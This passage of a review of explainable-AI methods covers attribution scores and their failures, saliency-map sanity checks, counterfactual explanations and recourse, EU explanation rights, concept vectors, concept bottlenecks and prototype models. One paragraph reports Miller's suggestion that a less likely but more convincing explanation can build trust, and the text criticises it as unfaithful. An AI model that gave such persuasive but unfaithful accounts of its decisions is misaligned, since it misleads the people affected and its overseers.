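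For example, the one-feature lender's model gives applicants earning $40,000 and $70,000 the same score, 2. If the baseline is an applicant earning $30,000, who scores 0, completeness requires income's attribution to be +2 for both, even though a little more income would help only the applicant earning $40,000.

The proof compares two models at a single input. Completeness fixes the difference between a model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but not its slope at the input. For any attribution score, one model can therefore rise at the input and another fall there, with both curving further away to reach the required value at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because features that have no effect in either model get a score of zero. The two models then have identical attribution scores, so any test based on these scores rejects the first hypothesis with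 the same probability p for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

This argument requires a baseline some distance from the input and a class of models flexible enough to include both bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its scores do show what changing a feature would do. The theorem also applies only to complete methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not complete, always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

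Because a worst case might be rare among models that people train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output responded, and checked whether the scores would have predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image test was demanding because each feature was a single pixel.

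Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. A lender who wants to know whether more income would help an applicant can enter a higher income and look at the score. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

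As an example of the mistake they warn against, they cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. As with the honours student, effects that cancel out could also produce a score of zero.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Heatmaps can look convincing because they outline the right object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map at each stage. Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map for an image of a bird even after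 all the parameters were random.

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model.

With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after several layers had become random, because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which preserves the shape of the image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and once the top layers were random, the new scores had almost no correlation with the original ones. Someone looking at a map that showed only the size of the scores could easily miss this change.

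Failing the parameter randomization test is more informative than passing it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that some maps may change partly because random parameters make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. Researchers sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image model and took the changed maps to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Passing only shows that the maps depend on the parameters, and a map computed from them by an arbitrary formula would pass too.

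### Disagreement and agreement between methods

Many users compare several methods, hoping the results will confirm one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one said the methods often disagreed. They counted it as a disagreement when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

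Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures, such as the fraction of top features that two explanations share. If two lists of five features share three, their agreement is 0.6. Across four datasets, eight models and six methods, they found frequent disagreement. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

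Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. Two scores with opposite signs can both be correct if their baselines differ, as with the refused applicant's income. Users therefore have to know which comparison each method makes, but the interviews suggest that many don't choose a method on that basis.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare users some confusion, but it helps them understand the model only if agreement is a sign of faithfulness.

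Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few internal features from a large dictionary. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive. They then scored 116 internal features for their contribution to the probe's output, using three methods: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. To measure causal effects, they increased each feature's activation and recorded how this changed the likelihood GPT-2 assigned to "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

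The three methods ranked the internal features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only about 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler, linear probe, the probe's own weights predicted the direction better than any of the three methods, with a correlation of 0.41.

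Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed internal feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

These results come from one small model, one of its layers and one task. The attribution scores explained the probe, while the interventions acted on GPT-2 itself, so the correlations may be low partly because the probe relies on different internal features from the ones GPT-2 uses. Even so, the three methods largely agreed with one another but predicted the measured effects poorly, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

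### In defence of attribution scores

A defender of attribution can accept the example of X1 + X2 and still argue that the scores are correct, because the model does add X2. Entering 4 instead of 3 for X2, with X1 unchanged, raises the output by 1. Janzing and colleagues defended marginal removal similarly, as an experiment on the program. Haufe and colleagues agree that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses. A developer needs to know which features those are before deleting unused ones from the data, since deleting a suppressor would be a mistake.

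This defence answers the complaint about suppressors but not the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns only the model's own behaviour. It also gives up much of what people want from an explanation. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and a doctor wants to know whether the model's reasons are medically sound.

Changing the value function, the v in Shapley's formula, is another proposed fix, but it can leave part of the problem in place. Suppose that Y and X2 are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that both happen to be 1, so X1 is 0. Marginal removal gives X1 a score of 0 and X2 a score of 1, so all the credit goes to the suppressor, X2, which is unrelated to Y. Conditional removal takes account of the correlation between the features, which lowers the suppressor's score to ½ and raises X1's to ½. Neither feature alone reveals Y in this case, but the two together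 do.

Wilming and colleagues found a value function that does give a suppressor a score of zero. It divides up the share of the variation in Y that the model accounts for, using each feature's weight and its correlation with Y. In this example, X1 gets all the credit. But these scores describe the model's accuracy over a whole dataset, so they cannot explain a single decision. They also change if one trains a separate model for each set of features. X2 then gets a quarter of the credit, because adding it to X1 improves the prediction.

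Defenders of attribution scores can also cite user studies in which people found them helpful. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) describes several such studies, but no method emerged as the most trustworthy, and people tended to prefer explanations that matched what they already believed. Such preferences are better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful to the model. A stronger argument for attribution is that it has exposed flaws in models, such as a classifier that relied on message headers to recognise posts about atheism. The scores drew attention to the headers, and the developers could check their effect by removing them and running the model again.

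Swamy and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop explaining opaque models after training and instead build neural networks that people can read. That would remove the doubt about whether an explanation matches the model, but Haufe and colleagues argue that readable models also have the problem of suppressors. For example, the formula X1 + X2 is easy to read, but finding out that X2 is unrelated to Y requires knowledge of the data.

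## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A loan applicant who asks why they were refused usually expected approval and wants to know what prevented it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that the everyday question "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?" Miller calls what happened (P) the fact and the alternative (Q) the foil, and the right answer depends on the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

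Answers to contrastive questions can be short, because they need only mention what differs between fact and foil. If a program labels a picture "spider", a full explanation would cover the animal's legs, eyes, and lack of wings or a sting. An explanation of why the label is "spider" rather than "beetle" can simply say that the animal has eight legs, not six.

### How people explain things to one another

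Miller concluded from a survey of more than 250 publications that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. The claim about contrast comes largely from philosophy, and some philosophers hold that a question asked out of curiosity need not have a foil, or contrasting alternative. Experiments give some support to the claim that explanations are contrastive. In one, psychologists asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those describing mentioned more features, while those explaining picked out the features that distinguished one category from another.

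There is more experimental evidence on how people select a few causes from many. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove into his car, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and people who had read that he left early tended to change the time. In another experiment, people read about a man who arrived home too late to save his wife after four delays. He had chosen only one of them, a stop at a bar, and most people imagined him not making that stop.

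People also prefer explanations with a single cause, sometimes even when a combination of causes is more likely. In one study, participants asked to explain a patient's symptoms favoured one disease over a combination of diseases, and many still did so when given figures showing that the combination was more probable.

In Miller's account, explanation is social in that people adapt it to the recipient. Participants in one experiment read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Participants talked about the circumstances of the fight if their partner already knew about George's character, and about his character if their partner already knew the circumstances.

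These experiments examined how people explain accidents, illnesses and fights. Miller extrapolates from them to AI, advising that a system should work out which foil the user has in mind, cite only the differences that matter, prefer abnormal or controllable causes, and keep track of what it has already explained. The closest evidence from computing is a series of user studies in which participants often asked "why not?" Miller accepts that the models from social science will need refinement before they suit machines.

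Part of Miller's advice also conflicts with faithfulness. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to build trust or get people to act positively. An explanation that gives only the most helpful of several true causes is still faithful, but replacing a true cause with a more agreeable one makes the explanation plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought might be the worst kind.

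### The nearest successful applicant

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. None of these aims requires users to know how the model works internally. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) regards the proposal as embodying Miller's principles, above all because it is contrastive. The proposal fits the other two principles less well, since a formula selects the causes and ignores what the recipient already knows.

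For a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, the method searches for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from the desired output, and d is the distance between the new input and the original. A program finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

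The refused applicant earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and scores 4, while the lender requires 15. Let d be the total change in income and debt, in thousands of dollars. With λ = 0.1, the best solution cuts the debt to 14.5 and raises the score to about 11.2, because the penalty for missing 15 is too weak to justify a bigger change. With λ = 1, the debt falls to 11.8 and the score reaches 14.6. As λ grows, the debt approaches 11.54, where the score is 30 − 11.54 − 3.46 = 15. The explanation is then: "If you had owed about $11,500 instead of $20,000, you would have got the loan."

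Raising income alone would also work, but it would have to reach $43,750, since 43.75 − 20 − 8.75 = 15. Income would change by 13.75, compared with 8.46 for debt. Which change counts as smaller depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the population median. Changes in a feature that varies widely then count for less. If this deviation is 15 for income and 5 for debt, the income change has a length of 0.92 and the debt change 1.69, so the nearest successful applicant is the one with a higher income.

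| How d measures distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 30 | 11.5 |
| Total change, each part divided by its deviation (15 and 5) | 43.75 | 20 |
| Straight-line distance | 33.8 | 14.1 |

Counterfactual explanations are easier to read when they change few features. Measuring the distance from the original input as the sum of the absolute changes to each feature tends to produce such explanations, whereas straight-line distance tends to spread the change over all the features.

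Attribution scores do not show what changes would have secured the loan. The scores of −8.5 for income and −13.5 for debt split the 22-point gap between the refused applicant and one baseline applicant, but the refused applicant needs only 11 more points and can get them without matching that baseline in either feature. Against another baseline, income scored +9, although a higher income would still have secured the loan.

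A counterfactual explanation requires a distance measure but not a baseline. It doesn't describe the role of the features it leaves unchanged, so an explanation that begins "If you had owed $11,500" doesn't show that income was irrelevant.

### Several answers, and some that nobody can use

All three rows of the table are true, so a lender that reports only one decides for the applicant which option to consider. That option might be the wrong one, since an applicant who can't earn more may still be able to pay off a debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which their search may find when it is run from different random inputs.

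Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student, the changes were an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and being white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

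Advice on how to change a decision is called algorithmic recourse. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) define it as explanation restricted to features that a person can feasibly change. They add that predicting the result of a suggested change requires a reliable causal model, because changing one feature may change others. For example, a new job might raise an applicant's income but reset their years with the current employer, which the lender's model may also use. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they considered such models hard to build and to explain to the public. Their explanations assume that all other features stay constant, which may not be true in practice.

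In the suppressor example, where X1 = Y − X2 and the model computes X1 + X2, a counterfactual recommendation might be to raise X2 by 1. The output rises by 1 if someone changes only that input to the model. But in the process that generated the data, raising X2 by 1 also lowers X1 by 1, so the output stays the same.

A change can also improve the score without improving what the score is meant to predict. Suppose the refused applicant borrows $8,500 from a relative and uses it to reduce the recorded debt to $11,500. The lender's model now approves the loan, although the applicant owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues warn that counterfactual advice is relevant only to the model's output and consider it irresponsible to apply it to the real outcome. In their medical example, treating a symptom may change a model's diagnosis without changing the underlying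 genetic condition.

The nearest counterfactual to an image may look identical to the original. Researchers can make a network mislabel a photograph with alterations too small to notice, and the altered photograph counts as a counterfactual because it is a nearby input with a different output. Wachter and colleagues argue that this happens because the search for a counterfactual leaves the space of real images. They concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

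### Why similar people can get opposite advice

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, so that similar people get similar explanations. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that robustness can be incompatible with giving useful advice. They count a counterfactual x′ for an input x as an attribution, since x′ − x assigns each feature a number. An attribution method provides recourse if, whenever a person can reach a satisfactory output with a limited change, the scores point in the direction of such a change. It is robust if its scores change continuously with the input.

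Their main example comes from van Erven's frustrated attempts to submit an acceptable photograph for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a program accepts the photograph if x² is at least 1, where x is how much brighter the person is than the background. The user can change x by at most 1.5.

1. At x = −0.8, the user can reach −1 but not +1, so the score for x must be negative.
2. At x = 0.8, the user can reach +1 but not −1, so the score must be positive.
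3. If the score changes continuously from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in between.
4. A score of zero points in no direction, yet every photograph in between could be fixed. The method therefore fails to provide recourse there.

No method can be robust and always provide recourse for this program. Integrated Gradients is continuous, so it does not always provide recourse. With a baseline of 0, it gives x a score of x², which is positive even when x is negative, so the score has the wrong sign at x = −0.8. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse, so it is not robust. Its recommendation changes from making the person darker than the background at x = −0.01 to making them lighter at x = 0.01.

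Fokkema and colleagues also tested photographs. For one that the program rejected, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel the same score. Changing every pixel equally would not have altered the contrast, but a darker background would have solved the problem.

The theorem shows that every attribution method fails on certain models, but it does not apply to all models. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that any input on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input, by straight-line distance, is then always unique and moves smoothly as the original input changes. The lender's rule meets this condition because a score of at least 15 is equivalent to (100 + income)(100 − debt) ≥ 11,500, which defines a convex region for debts below 100. But adding one squared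 feature to a linear model can cause the conflict, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most decision trees and neural networks.

If a method must give up one property, they would keep recourse, since steady advice is useless if it doesn't work. They also suggest listing every direction of change that works, so someone whose photograph has no contrast could be told that either a lighter or a darker background would do.

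### The Alien Zoo

A correct counterfactual can still fail to help anyone. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, cite a review which found that only one in three papers on counterfactual methods included user tests. They built an online game for such tests. Players decide how many leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, without knowing which plants affect the pack's growth. A model predicts that growth from their choices.

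Kuhl and colleagues ran two experiments in which people played a feeding game. Each experiment recruited 45 paid online workers, of whom 39 remained in the first and 43 in the second after checks for inattentive play. Each player made 12 feeding decisions and saw a summary of recent choices after every second one. Half the players also saw counterfactuals, which showed a different choice that would have produced a better result. In the first experiment, more of one plant helped only if the amounts of two others were right. In the second, whether it helped depended on only one other plant.

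In the first experiment, the packs of players with counterfactuals grew, while every player without them had the minimum pack of two by the last round. The groups differed statistically significantly from the ninth round. In the easier game, some players managed without counterfactuals, but those who had them were significantly ahead from the fifth round. Counterfactuals did not make players decide faster in either game.

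The comparison gives counterfactuals an advantage, because each one showed players a better move that they could copy without understanding it. Players' answers about which plants mattered are a better test of understanding. In the harder game, players with counterfactuals named an average of 3.0 correctly, against 1.9 for the others. In the easier game the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, a difference that could be due to chance, but everyone who had seen counterfactuals in that game recognised the main plant, compared with 57% of the others.

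Other tests that Kuhl and colleagues describe gave mixed results. Counterfactuals helped users of a simulated diabetes adviser identify the features it relied on, but did not improve their performance. In an experiment with an abstract system, people given "what if" explanations did no better than people given none. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that their own players, who had twelve attempts, learned more because they could act on each explanation immediately. People who are refused a loan rarely get that many attempts with immediate feedback.

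A companion study using the same game tested counterfactuals restricted to plausible inputs. This restriction should avoid the unrealistic cases that worried Wachter and colleagues, but in some settings the restricted counterfactuals may have been less useful to players than unrestricted ones.

### Legal rights to an explanation

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since recognised one. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An earlier ruling had found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her "meaningful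 information about the logic involved", and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the EU court what the company had to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union issued the judgment, in case C-203/22, in February 2025. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that the customer can tell which of her personal data it used. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests.

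A counterfactual could help an applicant challenge a lender's decision. An applicant who reads "if you had owed $11,500" but owes $11,000 has found an error in the lender's data. However, a counterfactual mentions only the features it changes, so by itself it would not show which data the lender used.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right extends to decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by machine. Article 86 concerns the decision already taken, so a lender could apparently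 comply without telling the applicant how to succeed next time.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but whether it does is unclear. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the law firm Cobalt lists credit assessment among the uses affected. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. But Section 1 of Chapter III sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that until those rules apply, the right covers no systems. In the meantime, a borrower refused by a fully automated decision can rely on the GDPR.

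## Explaining by concepts and by typical examples

Attribution scores and counterfactuals both describe a model through its input features. This works for a loan decision, where the features are income and debt. But the features of a photograph are pixels, and people don't explain why an animal is a zebra by listing pixels. They mention its stripes, or say that it looks like other zebras they have seen. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) argues that pixel scores may miss the right level of abstraction, because people often reason with concepts.

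### Concept activation vectors

An image network has no part labelled "striped", but stripes may still affect its outputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a post-hoc test for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether the "zebra" score depends on stripes, a user takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
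2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra photograph, check whether the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of v.

The last step uses a gradient. If a(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score, the photograph's sensitivity to the concept is

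S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Suppose the layer has only two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises its zebra score. A photograph with a gradient of (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same move lowers its score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.80. Only the signs count, so 80 tiny increases give the same result as 80 large ones, and the score doesn't measure how much stripes contribute.

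A score of 0.80 proves little by itself, because even a random set of pictures produces a direction. If the gradients of all the zebra photographs pointed roughly the same way, moving in almost any direction would raise the network's zebra score for nearly all of them or for nearly none. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with random concepts. If random sets of pictures also score about 0.80, stripes have no special connection with zebras. In one layer of a widely used image network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the repeated runs showed the result was spurious.

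Some concepts that passed the test were unsurprising, such as "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases, with "female" highly relevant to the label "apron" and one racial category to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade scored fairly high for grade 1, the mildest disease. This suggested why the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

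Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps for some of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

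As the 2017 paper describes the experiment, the workers never saw TCAV scores. But Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people were "almost always" right with them. Even then, answering correctly would be easy, since a worker with one score for the picture and another for the caption only has to pick the larger.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the network's internal features instead of a user's examples. It is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only the part of the output passing through one chosen internal feature. This splits a single heatmap for "zebra" into several, perhaps one for stripes and one for grass. A person names each feature by looking at the images in which it contributed most. Zhou and Jiang say the method offers insight into language models such as ChatGPT, but *XAI2Brain* describes that extension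 as an open research direction and says most applications are in vision.

### What a list of concepts can miss

A high TCAV score shows that a concept is related to an output, but other concepts may matter more. Yeh and colleagues measure what a list of concepts leaves out with a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

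The "accuracy from the concepts alone" is the best that any classifier can do when it receives only the strength of each concept in the input. If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the concepts alone give 70%, completeness is 60/80 = 0.75. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attribution scores.)

One missing concept can reduce completeness to zero. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, where each input is a fair coin toss. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output. A user who finds a low score should therefore look for more concepts before discarding those already listed.

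TCAV also measures the effect of a very small step in the activations, not what would happen if a picture gained stripes. Bjøru and colleagues propose measuring the larger change with a probability of sufficiency. Suppose a classifier labels 100 faces without glasses "young". If adding glasses would change the label to "old" for 30 of them, glasses are sufficient for the label "old" with a probability of 0.30. This is closer to how people talk about causes, but it requires a program that can redraw the face and, like algorithmic recourse, a reliable causal model. An error in either makes the explanation wrong. Bjøru and colleagues have so far demonstrated the idea on classifiers of celebrity photographs.

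### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for concepts after training. It has to predict named concepts first and compute its output from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

output = f(g(x))

where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns those scores into the output. Suppose a model of knee X-rays computes severity = 1 + 1.5 × (narrow joint) + 1 × (bone spur), where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It finds both, so the severity is 3.5. A radiologist who can see that the "spur" is a flaw in the image changes that concept to 0, and the severity falls to 2.5. The same change gives a counterfactual explanation: without the spur, the model would have graded the arthritis as milder. Like other counterfactuals, it describes the model and not the patient.

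Koh and colleagues built these models for knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, and for photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained f and g in three ways. Independent training trains f on the true concepts, sequential training trains f on the concepts that g predicts, and joint training trains f and g together. The table shows the error rates for birds.

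| Model | Errors in species | Errors in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on birds, but on X-rays all three versions had slightly lower average errors than the ordinary network. To measure the ordinary network's concept errors, Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its activations, much as TCAV does. These classifiers made almost three times as many errors as the bottleneck models, which suggests that an ordinary network may not represent a concept as a single clean direction. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects some of the concepts, the bottleneck models became much more accurate than the ordinary network.

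The labels in the bird experiment have a weakness. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even if its wings were out of sight. A network can match these labels by recognising a crow and listing the usual features of crows, without looking at the wings. The explanation "It is a crow because it has black wings" would then be backwards, because the network would have inferred the wings from the species. The X-ray labels describe individual knees, so they do not have this problem.

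*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc explanation methods to look for the parts of the input behind each learned concept, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. These methods have faults of their own, but the finding is consistent with what one would expect from the bird labels.

### Leakage

Even a correct concept score can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose species A and species B both have black wings, but a jointly trained network scores "black wings" at 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The final step chooses A if the score is above 0.9. The explanation shows "black wings: yes" for both birds, so a reader cannot tell why the model gave them different names. If a birdwatcher looking at B confirms that its wings are black and sets the score to 1, the model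 changes its answer from B, which was correct, to A.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes two main remedies that researchers have tried. One is to train f and g separately, so that the final accuracy doesn't influence the concept scores. The other is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which would make A and B identical in the example. The yes-or-no version tends to lose accuracy, because the decimals also carry legitimate information about uncertainty. In Park's tests, accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a set of pictures with 100 categories.

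Park recovers more than that by using the fact that concepts occur together. In an example with two equally common types of bird, 90% of the dark type have a black crown and 80% a black throat, while the figures for the pale type are 10% and 20%. The chance that a bird has a black throat is initially 0.50. If a person confirms a black crown, the chance that the bird is the dark type rises to 0.90, and the chance of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In a standard bottleneck model, correcting the crown leaves the throat unchanged. Park's model infers such types from the data, still passes on only a yes or no for each concept, and reached 72.4% on birds. Park also reports no leakage in experiments.

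Leakage is hard to notice from accuracy alone because it usually improves accuracy. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues (2025) measured the surplus information that concept scores carry about the output and one another. They found that these measures predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues classify texts from concept scores alone, much as Koh and colleagues did with images. Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts is enough to determine the next word of a paragraph. Sun and colleagues therefore give their text-generating model an unlabelled layer beside the concepts, and train it to keep information about the concepts out of that layer. Koh and colleagues had warned against such side channels, because if information about the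 input can reach the output by another route, nobody can change one concept in isolation.

### Prototypes: deciding by resemblance

A prototype model compares a new case with stored examples and gives it the label of those it resembles. Those examples serve as the explanation. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), compares parts of images. Each prototype is a patch from a training picture, such as the head of a particular cardinal. The network finds the best match to each prototype anywhere in the new picture, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results. If a bird matches a cardinal's head with a similarity of 4 and its wing with a similarity of 2, and the weights are 1.2 and 1.1, the score for "cardinal" is 4.8 + 2.2 = 7.0. The network predicts the species with the highest score.

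The xDNN classifier compares whole images. Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, first run each image through VGG-16, an existing image network, and take 4,096 activations as its description. The similarity between a new image x and a prototype p is

S = 1 / (1 + ‖x − p‖² / σ²)

where ‖x − p‖ is the distance between their descriptions and σ² reflects how widely the descriptions vary. Suppose σ² is 4. If the nearest "night" prototype to a photograph of a road is at a squared distance of 1, and the nearest "rainy night" prototype is at 4, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, and the label is "night". A user can read the result as a rule: if the image resembles this picture, or this one, or this one, then it is a night scene.

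Despite the name, some of xDNN's prototypes are not typical. The method goes through each class's training images one by one and gives each a density, which is higher the closer the image is to the class average. An image becomes a new prototype if its density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype, or at least as low. If the existing prototypes have densities of 0.6 and 0.4, an image at 0.7 or 0.3 would become a prototype, while an image at 0.5 would join the nearest existing one. Keeping unusual examples may help the classifier, but a user would be wrong to assume that every image in the rule is typical of its class.

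Zhou and Jiang recommend prototypes because they match how people categorise the world, in contrast to "statistical methods that rely on averages". They support this by citing two methods for choosing prototypes by computer and a machine-learning textbook, none of which is a study of how people categorise. Psychology does offer some support. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people recognise typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, faster than unusual ones. But prototype theory explains this by a mental summary of the category's usual properties, which need not match any bird that anyone has seen and is much closer to an average than Zhou and Jiang suggest.

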